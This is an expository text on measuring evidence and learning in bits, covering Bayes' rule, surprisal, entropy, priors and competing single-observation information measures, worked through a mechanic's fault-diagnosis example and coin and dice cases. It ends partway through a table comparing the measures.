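# Measuring evidence and learning in bits

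## Uncertainty, evidence and the bit

A bit is a unit of information, equal to the amount gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand, as with a fair coin toss. Engineers use bits to measure messages and storage, but bits can also measure evidence, such as how much a blood test or a line in a log file reduces someone's uncertainty about a question. Calculating that reduction requires a list of possible answers, a probability for each, and a rule for updating the probabilities after an observation.

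### Beliefs as probabilities

Suppose a machine has broken down and the fault has one of four possible causes, A, B, C or D. This list is the hypothesis space, a set of possible answers of which exactly one is right. Based on past repairs of similar machines, a mechanic gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. These probabilities, which add up to 1, form the prior, which the mechanic holds before examining anything. The mechanic's probabilities after an observation form the posterior.

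A probability in this sense describes a state of knowledge. The fault has one cause regardless of what anyone believes, but a colleague with different experience could assign different probabilities to the possible causes without either person being wrong. Statisticians call this reading of probability Bayesian, and *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (Duersch and Catanach, 2019) traces it back to Laplace.

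Bayes' rule determines how the prior turns into the posterior. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015, the date of the modern typeset edition), which Alan Turing wrote while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, gives a simple example. It supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. Turing called these figures "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". Of sixty men, twelve would die of heart failure, eight of them in bed, and forty-eight would die of other causes, twelve of them in bed. Eight of the twenty deaths in bed are therefore from heart failure, so learning that a man died in bed raises the probability that he died of heart failure from 20 per cent to 40.

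In words: multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then divide all the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. As a formula, with h for a hypothesis and e for the evidence:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

The upright bar means "given". P(e), the probability of the evidence before it came in, is the sum of P(h) × P(e | h) over all the hypotheses. For the man who died in bed, P(e) is 1/5 × 2/3 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/3, so the posterior for heart failure is 2/15 divided by 1/3, or 2/5.

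Some evidence rules out a hypothesis. If the mechanic runs an infallible test on the part behind cause A and finds it sound, P(e | A) is 0, and P(e | h) is 1 for each of the other three causes. P(e) is then 1/2, and dividing by it doubles the probabilities of those three causes. B rises to 1/2, and C and D rise to 1/4 each, so B is still twice as probable as C.

### Surprisal, and why logarithms

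How unexpected was an event? Its surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the learner (whoever or whatever holds the probabilities) gave to the event before it happened:

s = −log2 P

The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power of 2 that yields it, so log2 8 is 3 and log2 (1/8) is −3. The minus sign in the surprisal formula makes the result positive. The surprisal is 1 bit if the cause turns out to be A, 2 bits if it is B, and 3 bits if it is C or D. An event the learner was already certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits, which Chernowitz (2026) describes in *Leveraged Learning* as "nothing new". Surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Researchers apply the same formula to language models. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) defines the surprisal of a token (a word or part of a word)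 from its probability given the preceding text.

One can also read the number of bits as a count of halvings. The essay *Bayesian information theory* (2021) starts with eight equally likely strings of zeros and ones, two of which begin with 0. Seeing a 0 first cuts the set from eight to two, which is two halvings, or 2 bits. Seeing a 1 first leaves six strings, which is less than one halving, or −log2 (6/8) ≈ 0.415 bits. If a 0 follows the 1, three of those six remain. This is exactly one more halving, and the total of about 1.415 bits equals −log2 (3/8), the value for going directly from eight strings to three.

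Surprisal uses a logarithm so that the parts add up to the whole. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Suppose a second machine of the same type breaks down for reasons unrelated to the first. The probability that the first machine has fault A and the second has fault B is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The surprisal is 3 bits, the sum of 1 bit for the first machine and 2 bits for the second.

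When events are connected, the probability of each has to take the earlier ones into account. Suppose the mechanic clears A, then clears B, and then finds that the cause is C. Clearing A had a probability of 1/2. With A ruled out, clearing B also had a probability of 1/2, as did finding C after that. Each event therefore carries 1 bit, and the total of 3 bits equals the surprisal of C under the original prior. Taking all three probabilities from the original prior would give 1/2, 3/4 and 1/8, for a total of 4.415 bits, which counts some of the information twice.

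Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory, gave engineering reasons for measuring information with logarithms. Adding one relay (an on-off switch) to a group doubles the number of states the group can be in, which adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and the logarithm gives this result because two cards have the square of the number of possible patterns on one. The choice of base sets the unit. Base 2 gives the bit, a contraction of "binary digit" that Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey, and base 10 gives the decimal digit, which is worth about 3.32 bits.

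### Entropy

Before the mechanic opens the machine, nobody can say which surprisal will turn up, but the prior does fix the average. Shannon called this average the entropy of the probabilities, and it is the standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log2 p

The sign Σ means that one adds up the term for every hypothesis. For the fault the sum goes as follows.

| Cause | Prior probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
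|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Entropy | | | 1.75 |

Entropy is 0 only when one hypothesis has probability 1. For a given number of hypotheses, it is greatest when all are equally probable. A novice who gave each of the four causes a probability of 1/4 would have an entropy of log2 4, or 2 bits, so the mechanic's experience has removed a quarter of a bit of uncertainty before the work starts.

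Shannon proved that the formula above is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that meets three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities. It should grow with the number of options when they are equally likely. And it should be the same whether a choice is made in one step or split into two, with the second step weighted by how often it occurs. The fault example illustrates the third requirement. Choosing between A and everything else is an even choice, worth 1 bit. Half of the time a second choice follows, among B, C and D at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and its entropy is 1.5 bits. The total is 1 + 1/2 × 1.5 = 1.75 bits, the same as for the single-step choice. Shannon did not rely on this theorem, however, and wrote that the real justification of the definition would lie in its implications.

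The most tangible implication concerns the length of codes. Shannon's own example was a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with the mechanic's four probabilities. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entropy, and Short Codes*, reads a code of this kind as a series of yes-or-no questions. Is it A? Half of the time the answer is yes and the search is over. If not, is it B? If not, is it C? Either answer to that last question settles the matter. A takes one question, B two, C and D three each, and the average is

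1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75.

A mechanic who splits the list in half, first asking whether the cause is A or B, always needs two questions. Asking about the rarest causes first (D, then C, then B) takes 2.625 questions on average, and no scheme can average fewer than 1.75.

The match is exact here because every probability is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With probabilities of 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, the entropy is about 1.91 bits, but the best series of questions still takes 2 on average, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out. A system with two possible states, at 7/8 and 1/8, has an entropy of only 0.54 bits, but identifying its state takes one full question. Asking about several systems together removes most of the difference. Another reader took two such independent systems and asked first whether both were in their likelier state, which brings the average to 87/64 questions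 for the pair, or 0.68 per system. Larger batches can bring the average per system arbitrarily close to 0.54. Even for a single item, the best scheme averages less than one question more than the entropy.

### From messages to evidence

Shannon was writing about telegraphy and telephony, and in his 1948 paper he treated meaning as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". For the engineer, the sender picks one message from a set and the receiver has to find out which. The amount of information doesn't depend on whether the message is true, or about anything at all.

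Scoring evidence about the world had started in secret a few years earlier. Turing's paper mentions that Hitler was 52, which dates it to 1941 or 1942. It adds two more facts to the heart-failure example: the dead man's father died of heart failure, and the man's bedroom was on the ground floor. In Turing's invented statistics, dying in bed is 8/3 times as probable for a heart-failure victim as for other men, having a father who died of heart failure is 12/5 times as probable, and sleeping on the ground floor is 10 times as probable. If the three facts are independent among the heart-failure victims, and also among the other men, the factors multiply to 64. Codebreaking could involve thousands of such factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying them, using his own unit, the deciban. Together the three facts provide exactly 6 bits of evidence, which doubles the odds on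 heart failure six times, from 4 to 1 against to 16 to 1 on.

I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's at Bletchley Park, brought this way of thinking into the open statistical literature. Shiu (2024) writes in *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics* that Good wrote the first draft of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1946, and that Turing was among its readers. Cambridge University Press declined the book, another publisher released it in 1950, and one reviewer predicted that statisticians in general would not accept its approach.

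The British statistician Dennis Lindley then applied Shannon's measure to experiments. His paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) deals with experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes this step using Shannon's model of a noisy communication line, with the unknown quantity as the message and the data as the line. In the mechanic's case, the message is the cause of the fault and the noisy line is an imperfect test.

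Lindley's measure needs a prior, and some statisticians objected to that. *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I* (2016), a 1964 paper cited here by the date of its online edition, set out to measure the information in an experiment without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. It cited Lindley's view that Bayesian ideas seemed necessary for this. Measuring gains in belief requires the Bayesian approach, because without a prior there is no belief for the evidence to change.

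### What counts as gained

Information gained, in the sense that descends from Lindley, is the change in belief from a prior to a posterior over the same list of answers to a stated question. Several quantities measure aspects of that change in bits, and they can give different values for the same observation. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, attributes part of the confusion to the use of one word for the information in an experiment, in a single observation and in a probability distribution.

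The amount of data that someone receives or stores is also measured in bits, but it is different from the amount of uncertainty the data removes. A one-megabyte log file takes up eight million bits on a disk, but it can remove at most 1.75 bits of the mechanic's uncertainty about the cause of the fault, because the mechanic had only that much to begin with. The file removes no uncertainty about the fault if every line is about the colour of the paint.

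Shannon calculated how much the number of binary digits received over a noisy line can differ from the number of bits of information they carry. In his example, a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and one in a hundred arrives wrong. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty has an entropy of 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second. The receiver therefore gets 919 bits of information a second, rather than the 990 found by subtracting only the ten errors. If the noise grows until what arrives is unrelated to what was sent, half of the digits are still correct by chance, as they would be if the receiver tossed a coin, but the 1,000 digits arriving each second carry no information about the message.

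The number of questions, like the number of digits, is the wrong measure of how much information someone receives. Chernowitz makes this point about learners in general, because they could partly predict some of the answers. The mechanic can ask "Is it A?" or "Is it D?", and either answer fits in one binary digit. The answer about A is equally likely to be yes or no, so it carries 1 bit. The answer about D will be no seven times out of eight, so it carries 0.54 bits on average.

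## Stating the question and the starting beliefs

How many bits an observation is worth depends on what someone wants to know and what they believed beforehand. Entropy reduction, the prior's entropy minus the posterior's, is the simplest measure to start with because it needs only those two sets of probabilities.

### The question

Someone rolls a fair die out of sight and truthfully reports that the result is above 3. If the question is which face came up, the report reduces the six equally likely answers to three. The entropy falls from log2 6 ≈ 2.585 bits to log2 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the report provides exactly 1 bit of information.

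If the question is whether the number is even, the prior is 1/2 for each answer, with an entropy of 1 bit. Two of the three remaining faces (4 and 6) are even, so the posterior is 2/3 and 1/3. Its entropy is

2/3 × log2 (3/2) + 1/3 × log2 3 ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918,

and the gain is only about 0.08 bits. Had the report been "above 2", it would have given 0.585 bits about the face and nothing at all about evenness, since two of the four remaining faces are even. And for someone who only wants to know whether the die shows a six, "above 3" increases the uncertainty. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to an even chance, and the entropy goes up from 0.65 bits to 0.92.

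*Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification* (2017) uses a ratio of entropies to measure how far one question of this kind answers another. For the die, "Is it above 3?" has an entropy of 1 bit and "Which face is it?" has an entropy of 2.585 bits, so answering the first question answers about 39 per cent of the second.

Statisticians face the same problem when they must choose between learning about a cause and predicting its next outcome. Suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The probability that it is the 80-per-cent coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.28 bits of information about which coin it is. The probability of heads on the next toss rises only to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, a gain of 0.10 bits about that toss. Ebrahimi and colleagues proved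 that when the unknown cause is the only link between observations, as it is here, a sample on average never gives more information about the next outcome than about the cause. They also point out that the best experiment for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

### The prior

In the earlier example, the mechanic gave the four causes, A to D, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the novice gave each cause 1/4. An infallible test now rules out C and D. The mechanic is left with 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so the entropy of the mechanic's beliefs falls from 1.75 bits to 0.92, a gain of 0.83 bits. The novice's entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. A colleague who was already certain of A gains no information from the test.

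More data usually makes the beliefs of people with different priors converge, but not their counts of bits. Once the mechanic and the novice both know the cause for certain, their posteriors are identical, but the mechanic has removed 1.75 bits of uncertainty and the novice 2.

Even priors that statisticians designed to be neutral give different counts of the bits learned from the same data. *Quantifying the information of the prior and likelihood in parametric Bayesian modeling* (Gopalan, 2015) analyzes a two-stage process in which 29 of 30 trials passed the first stage and 2 of those 29 passed the second. It measures the shift from prior to posterior by KL divergence, which in bits is the posterior average of log2(posterior/prior). Converted to bits, the information gained about the two pass rates was 5.09 with a flat prior, but 4.28 and 3.68 with two standard "noninformative" priors. Those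 two priors put extra probability on pass rates near 0 and 1, where the data fell, so the data shifted them less.

A uniform prior suits someone with no reason to favour any answer. Duersch and Catanach justify it by the principle that nobody should break a symmetry of belief without a reason. But a uniform prior depends on how someone lists the possible answers. If the novice splits cause A into two separate causes, a uniform prior over the resulting five causes raises A's total probability from 1/4 to 2/5, though the novice has learned nothing about machines.

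A uniform prior can also exclude an answer by accident. Suppose every case observed so far fits a general law, and the question is whether the law has any exceptions. If the true proportion of fitting cases is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then a proportion of exactly 1 has probability 0, and no number of observations can raise it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes Haldane's 1932 alternative, which gives the exact law half of the probability and spreads the other half evenly between 0 and 1. A run of n cases without exception has probability 1 under the law and 1/(n + 1) under the even spread, so the law's posterior probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten cases that is 11/12, a gain of 0.59 bits about whether the law is exact. With the uniform prior alone, the same ten cases give 0 bits.

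Where records of comparable cases exist, their frequencies are a good source of starting probabilities. Average surprisal is lowest when the stated probabilities match the actual ones, a standard inequality that Strimmer (2026) sets out in *From Physics to Statistics*. If past repairs are a fair guide, the mechanic will average 1.75 bits of surprisal on learning the cause, and the novice 2 bits. Someone who had the mechanic's probabilities in reverse order would average 2.625 bits. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide which cases are comparable, for example whether repairs to old machines count as evidence about a new model.

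When hypotheses have no track record, a simplicity-weighted prior can set their starting probabilities. It gives each hypothesis a probability of 2^−L, where L is its description length in bits, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts out about a thousandth as probable. This penalises explanations that merely store the data they are supposed to explain.

An elicited prior comes from asking experts, and can draw on knowledge that isn't in any database. But Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that people can supply broad judgements and a few probabilities accurately, whereas a full prior over a continuous quantity consists of infinitely many probability statements. In practice an analyst fits a convenient curve to a few answers, so part of the resulting number of bits comes from the choice of curve. Any published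 number of bits means little unless the prior is reported with it, and recomputing the number under one or two other priors shows how much the choice of prior matters.

### Continuous quantities

Lengths and temperatures don't come as a list of answers. Their probabilities take the form of a density p(x), and the area under the density between two values is the probability that the quantity lies between them. Shannon adapted the entropy formula by replacing the sum with an integral:

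H = −∫ p(x) log2 p(x) dx

Suppose the side of a square plot of land is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 metres. The density is 1/8 throughout, and the entropy is log2 8 = 3 bits. In millimetres the density is 1/8000 and the entropy is 12.97 bits, and in units of 16 metres the entropy is −1 bit, although nobody's knowledge of the plot has changed. An exact length would take infinitely many binary digits to write down, so the entropy can only measure the spread relative to one unit of the chosen scale. Shannon called the measurement "relative to the coordinate system".

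Changing the unit of length does not change the gain. If a surveyor reports that the side is under 2 metres, the entropy falls by 2 bits, from 3 to 1 with lengths in metres or from 12.97 to 10.97 with lengths in millimetres.

The question could instead be about the plot's area. Side and area determine each other, but squaring stretches the scale unevenly. Sides from 0 to 2 metres become areas from 0 to 4 square metres, while sides from 6 to 8 metres become areas from 36 to 64. Under Shannon's rule for a change of variable, the entropy of the area is the entropy of the side plus the average of log2 of the stretching factor, which is 2x for a side of length x. For a side spread evenly from 0 to L, that average is 1 + log2 L − 1.443. The prior entropy of the area is therefore 3 + 2.557 = 5.557 bits. After the report "under 2 metres" it is 1 + 0.557 = 1.557 bits, so the same report now appears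 to give 4 bits.

The surveyor could have made any of four equally likely reports:

| Report about the side | Entropy reduction for the side (bits) | Entropy reduction for the area (bits) | KL divergence for either (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 m | 2 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 m | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 m | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 6 to 8 m | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |

KL divergence stays at 2 bits because it uses the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density. Each report multiplies the density by four wherever the side can still lie. Squaring the side changes both densities at a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

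The averages also agree. The four posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, add up to the prior, so the correction for stretching is on average the same before and after the report. The shared average is the expected information gain. According to Gopalan, Lindley noted in 1956 that the entropy difference for a single observation changes with the choice of variable, but the average does not. Shannon stated that a difference of two entropies doesn't depend on the coordinates. This is consistent with Lindley's point because Shannon's statement concerned rates of information, which are averages.

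Ebrahimi and colleagues give the general rule that entropy differences stay the same only under linear changes of variable, such as a change of unit, while KL divergence and expected information gain stay the same under every one-to-one change. If a change merges values, KL divergence can decrease but not increase. For example, merging the die's six faces into odd and even cut the gain from 1 bit to 0.08 bits.

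Even after rounding, entropy depends on the choice of scale. Recording the side to the nearest centimetre gives about 800 possible values and an ordinary entropy of 9.64 bits, but equal steps in side are unequal steps in area. For a continuous quantity, KL divergence or expected gain is safer to report.

### When the true answer is not on the list

Suppose the machine's real fault is a loose cable, which is not among the mechanic's four causes. Infallible tests rule out A, B and C in turn. Bayes' rule then gives D a probability of 1, and the entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 0. By this measure the mechanic has nothing left to learn, yet the mechanic is certain of something false. None of the three results revealed the error, because all three were certain if D was the cause. The mechanic discovers it only by testing D and finding no fault there, a result that had probability 0 if D was the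 cause.

Noisy evidence can produce the same false certainty. Suppose the coin from the bag is fair, but the list still contains only the 80-per-cent coin and the 20-per-cent coin. Each head multiplies the odds on the 80-per-cent coin by 4, which is 2 bits of evidence, and each tail takes 2 bits away. A run of 55 heads and 45 tails leaves 20 bits in favour of the 80-per-cent coin, or odds of about a million to one, and the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.00002. A fair coin produces a lead at least this large, for one coin or the other, in about 37 per cent of runs of 100 tosses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) analyses the same two hypotheses.

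Further tosses don't settle the matter, because the lead keeps shifting from one side to the other. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that when every listed hypothesis is false, updating concentrates on the best available approximation, or can alternate forever between several that are equally good. Jewson notes that more data generally does not fix a wrong model, although it does reduce the influence of the prior.

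This happens in published research. Biologists had long noticed suspiciously high posterior probabilities for evolutionary trees. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) attributes them to comparisons between models that are nearly equally wrong. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

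In the coin example, surprisal reveals the error. If the 80-per-cent hypothesis were true, 100 tosses would have a total surprisal under it of about 72 bits, with a standard deviation of 8. The actual total is 122 bits, more than six standard deviations too high, and under the 20-per-cent hypothesis it is 142. Each total has to be compared with the total expected under the same hypothesis. Under the hypothesis that a coin is fair, every toss has a surprisal of 1 bit, so a large total after many tosses is not evidence against that hypothesis.

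A single high surprisal may only mean that the observation is wrong. Duersch and Catanach deliberately mislabelled some images of handwritten digits. Their model gave one image of a 0 a 95.2 per cent probability of being a 0. The false label "3" had a surprisal of 10.44 bits, compared with 0.07 bits for the correct label. Surprisal that stays high under every hypothesis suggests a problem with the list of hypotheses instead.

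The hypotheses should also be scored separately. When a learner is undecided between the two coins, the combined forecast is 50 per cent heads, which is exactly right for a fair coin even though neither hypothesis is. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* treats a large lead for the combined forecasts as a warning sign. If the list and the prior are right, the probability that the combined forecasts beat a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K bits or more is at most 2 to the power of −K. In one simulation with a wrong model, the combined forecasts were ahead by more than 43 bits after about 90 observations.

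The usual precaution is to include a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". Suppose the mechanic had given it a probability of 1/16 and scaled down the four listed causes so that the total remained 1. After the tests rule out A, B and C, the probability of D is 15/23, or 65 per cent, and the probability of "something else" is 35 per cent. The entropy is 0.93 bits instead of 0, so the mechanic has a good reason to look further before replacing the part.

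That calculation was possible because it is clear what "something else" predicts: if the fault lies elsewhere, parts A, B and C are sound. Often nobody knows what "something else" would predict. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines competing theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, acknowledges that its list of theories is incomplete. It considers adding an "Unknown Theory X", but it is hard to know how probable that theory should be and what it would predict about the systems. In particle physics, *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) solves part of this problem with a separate catch-all for each piece of evidence, defined as the existence of some other viable theory that explains it. This fixes what the catch-all predicts, but its prior probability is still a matter of judgement.

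For the coins, a catch-all could be "some other bias, with all values equally likely". The run of 55 heads and 45 tails has a surprisal of 102 bits under this catch-all, 20 bits less than under the 80-per-cent hypothesis. Even if the catch-all had started at 1 per cent, with the rest split equally between the two coins, it would now be about 20,000 times as probable as the 80-per-cent coin. But the catch-all doesn't account for patterns in the order of the tosses. Strictly alternating heads and tails would have a surprisal of 103 bits under it, even though every toss after the first could be predicted from a rule of alternation.

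Once someone thinks of the missing hypothesis, it needs a prior, which is hard to set honestly after seeing the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes using the simplicity weighting to set it, then updating on all the old evidence as if the hypothesis had been on the list from the start. The earlier gains in bits then have to be recalculated, because the prior entropy has changed.

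Two listed hypotheses can be compared without this correction. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) notes that finding real probabilities ideally requires considering every possible explanation, but finding the odds between two ideas does not. The 20 bits in favour of the 80-per-cent coin over the 20-per-cent coin are therefore correct, even though the actual coin has a different bias from both.

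## The gain from a single observation

So far we have assumed that the mechanic's tests are infallible, but most real tests are not. When a test is fallible, different ways of counting bits can give different answers, even about whether we gained anything from a result.

Suppose the mechanic, starting from the same prior as before, runs a quick electrical test. The test comes out positive with probability 1/8 if the cause is A and with probability 1/2 if it is any of the others. A positive result therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/16, and a negative one 11/16. Bayes' rule gives these posteriors:

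| Cause | Prior | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.2 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.2 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

### Three measures of one result

As before, entropy reduction is the drop in entropy, here for a result e:

ER(e) = H(prior) − H(posterior)

After a positive result, the posterior entropy is 0.6 × log2 5 + 0.4 × log2 2.5 ≈ 1.92 bits. This is 0.17 bits more than the prior entropy of 1.75 bits, so the mechanic is less certain than before. After a negative result, the entropy is 1.49 bits, which is 0.26 bits less than the prior entropy.

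KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the posterior average of log2(posterior/prior):

KL(e) = Σ P(h | e) log2 [P(h | e) / P(h)]

A positive result multiplies the probability of A by 0.4 and the probabilities of the other three by 1.6. The divergence is 0.2 × log2 0.4 + 0.8 × log2 1.6 ≈ −0.264 + 0.542 = 0.278 bits. A negative result multiplies the probability of A by 14/11 and the others by 8/11, which gives 0.054 bits. KL divergence is never negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1. Applying this inequality to each ratio P(h) / P(h | e) shows that minus the divergence is at most the sum of the priors minus the sum of the posteriors, which is at most 0.

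Gain towards the truth uses only the hypothesis that is actually true, t:

G(e) = log2 [P(t | e) / P(t)]

If the cause is C, a positive result raises its probability from 0.125 to 0.2, a gain of 0.68 bits. If the cause is A, the gain from the same result is −1.32 bits. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, call this quantity pointwise mutual information, and call an observation "misinformative" when the value is negative. They express it as the surprisal of the observation minus its surprisal given the truth. A positive result has a surprisal of 1.68 bits. Given that the cause is C, its surprisal is 1 bit, so the gain is 0.68 bits.

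| Measure (bits) | Positive result | Negative result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction | −0.17 | 0.26 | 0.124 |
| KL divergence | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.124 |
| Gain towards the truth if the cause is A | −1.32 | 0.35 | 0.139 |
| Gain towards the truth if it is B, C or D | 0.68 | −0.46 | 0.109 |

The averages in the top two rows weight the results by 5/16 and 11/16. Those in the bottom two rows weight them by their frequencies when the row's cause is the real one, which are 1/8 and 7/8 for A.

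Entropy reduction ranks the negative result higher, while KL divergence gives the positive result a value five times as large. The reason is clearer if the mechanic's question is split into "Is it A?" and, if not, "Which of the others is it?" The test bears directly only on the first question, since B, C and D keep their proportions of 2 to 1 to 1 whatever the result. On that question, a positive result moves the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8, and both measures give 0.278 bits. But the mechanic is now more likely to have to answer the second question, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. That question contributed 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 bits to the total uncertainty before the test and contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 bits afterwards. The total entropy reduction is therefore 0.278 − 0.45 = −0.172 bits, which means the mechanic has learned something about A but is more uncertain about the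 cause overall.

### Why the averages agree

Both formulas contain the posterior entropy with a minus sign, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Writing s(h) for the surprisal that hypothesis h has under the prior, what remains is

KL(e) − ER(e) = Σ P(h | e) s(h) − Σ P(h) s(h).

The right-hand side is the change in the average of the old surprisals when they are weighted by the posterior instead of the prior. The mechanic's four causes have surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which average 1.75 bits under the prior. A positive result raises the average to 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 bits, a change of 0.45 bits. A negative result lowers it to 17/11 bits, a change of −0.205 bits.

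The right-hand side averages to 0 over the possible results because the posteriors average out to the prior. For each hypothesis, the sum of P(e) × P(h | e) over all results is the total probability of h, which is P(h). In the example, 5/16 × 0.45 and 11/16 × 0.205 are both 0.141 and have opposite signs, so they cancel. The shared average, here 0.124 bits, is the expected information gain, or mutual information. It can't be negative because it is an average of KL divergences.

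The same formula shows when the two measures will disagree about a single result. KL divergence is larger than entropy reduction when the evidence favours hypotheses that looked improbable, and smaller when it favours those that already looked probable. With a uniform prior, every hypothesis has the same surprisal, so the two measures always agree. The novice who started with 1/4 on each cause would gain 0.146 bits from a positive result by either measure. Duersch and Catanach tested a digit classifier using a uniform prior over the ten digits, so both measures give 3.02 bits for its prediction that the image was a 0.

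Even specialists sometimes confuse the average gain with the gain from a single result. In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis (2021) describes replying on Twitter that information gain can't be negative, which contradicted a table in a paper Gureckis had co-written. Information theorists often use "information gain" to mean the average over all results, while in statistics and cognitive science it usually means the reduction in entropy from one result. Lindley allowed for negative values in 1956, writing that a surprising value may result in "our being less sure about θ than before the experiment" (quoted in Gureckis, 2021), where θ is the unknown quantity.

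The guarantee about the average holds only when results come as often as the learner's prior predicts. Gureckis cites simulations by Fred Callaway in which the prior is so far off that entropy reduction is negative even on average. Something similar could happen to the mechanic if a fault missing from the list made the test positive 70 per cent of the time. The average entropy reduction across such machines would be 0.7 × (−0.172) + 0.3 × 0.259 ≈ −0.04 bits. KL divergence would average 0.21 bits on the same machines, even though the mechanic would still give the actual fault zero probability.

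The average gain towards the truth is never negative, whichever cause is the true one, as long as that cause is on the list and the test behaves as the mechanic believes. This holds even if the prior is badly chosen. For a true cause t, the average gain is the KL divergence between the probabilities of the results given t and their overall probabilities under the mechanic's beliefs. So both of the bottom rows in the table have positive averages even though each contains a loss.

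### No measure has every desirable property

Blachman (1968), in *The amount of information that y gives about X*, showed that no measure for a single observed value keeps all the attractive properties of Shannon's average. Requiring additivity leads to entropy reduction, which can be negative, while requiring either non-negativity or independence from the choice of coordinates leads to a different formula, which Blachman considered "the more useful and accepted".

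Three decades later, neuroscientists faced the same choice and made the opposite one. In *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, DeWeese and Meister (1999) asked how much a single response of a nerve cell conveys about what an animal is seeing. The usual measure was KL divergence. They objected that its values for successive observations do not add up to its value for all of them together, and proved that entropy reduction is the only definition that is additive. According to *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), they also proved that KL divergence is the only one that is never negative.

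"Only" here means among measures that average to the expected information gain. There are infinitely many of those, since any weighted average of KL divergence and entropy reduction qualifies, as Bezzi points out in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*. These mixes can be negative. Suppose weak evidence moves one percentage point of probability from A to D, so that A falls from 0.5 to 0.49 and D rises from 0.125 to 0.135. The entropy rises by 0.019 bits, but the KL divergence is only 0.0007 bits, because for small shifts it shrinks with the square of the shift. A mix with only 4 per cent entropy reduction would therefore be negative, and with weaker evidence an even smaller share would be enough.

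Bezzi compares four candidate measures from the neuroscience literature. Neuroscientists usually treat a cell's response as the observation and the possible stimuli as the hypotheses, as in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014). Bezzi instead measures what one stimulus conveys about the responses, so here the stimulus is the observation and the responses are the hypotheses. Two of the measures are KL divergence and entropy reduction. The third, by Butts, is how much knowing the right hypothesis would have reduced uncertainty about the observation, averaged over the posterior. The fourth, from earlier work by Bezzi and colleagues, is the expected information gain from learning only whether this particular observation occurred. For the mechanic's test, the four measures give the following values.

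| Measure | Positive result (bits) | Negative result (bits) | Never negative | Adds up over successive observations | Averages to the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.28 | 0.05 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entropy reduction | −0.17 | 0.26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Butts's measure | −0.01 | 0.19 | No | No | Yes |
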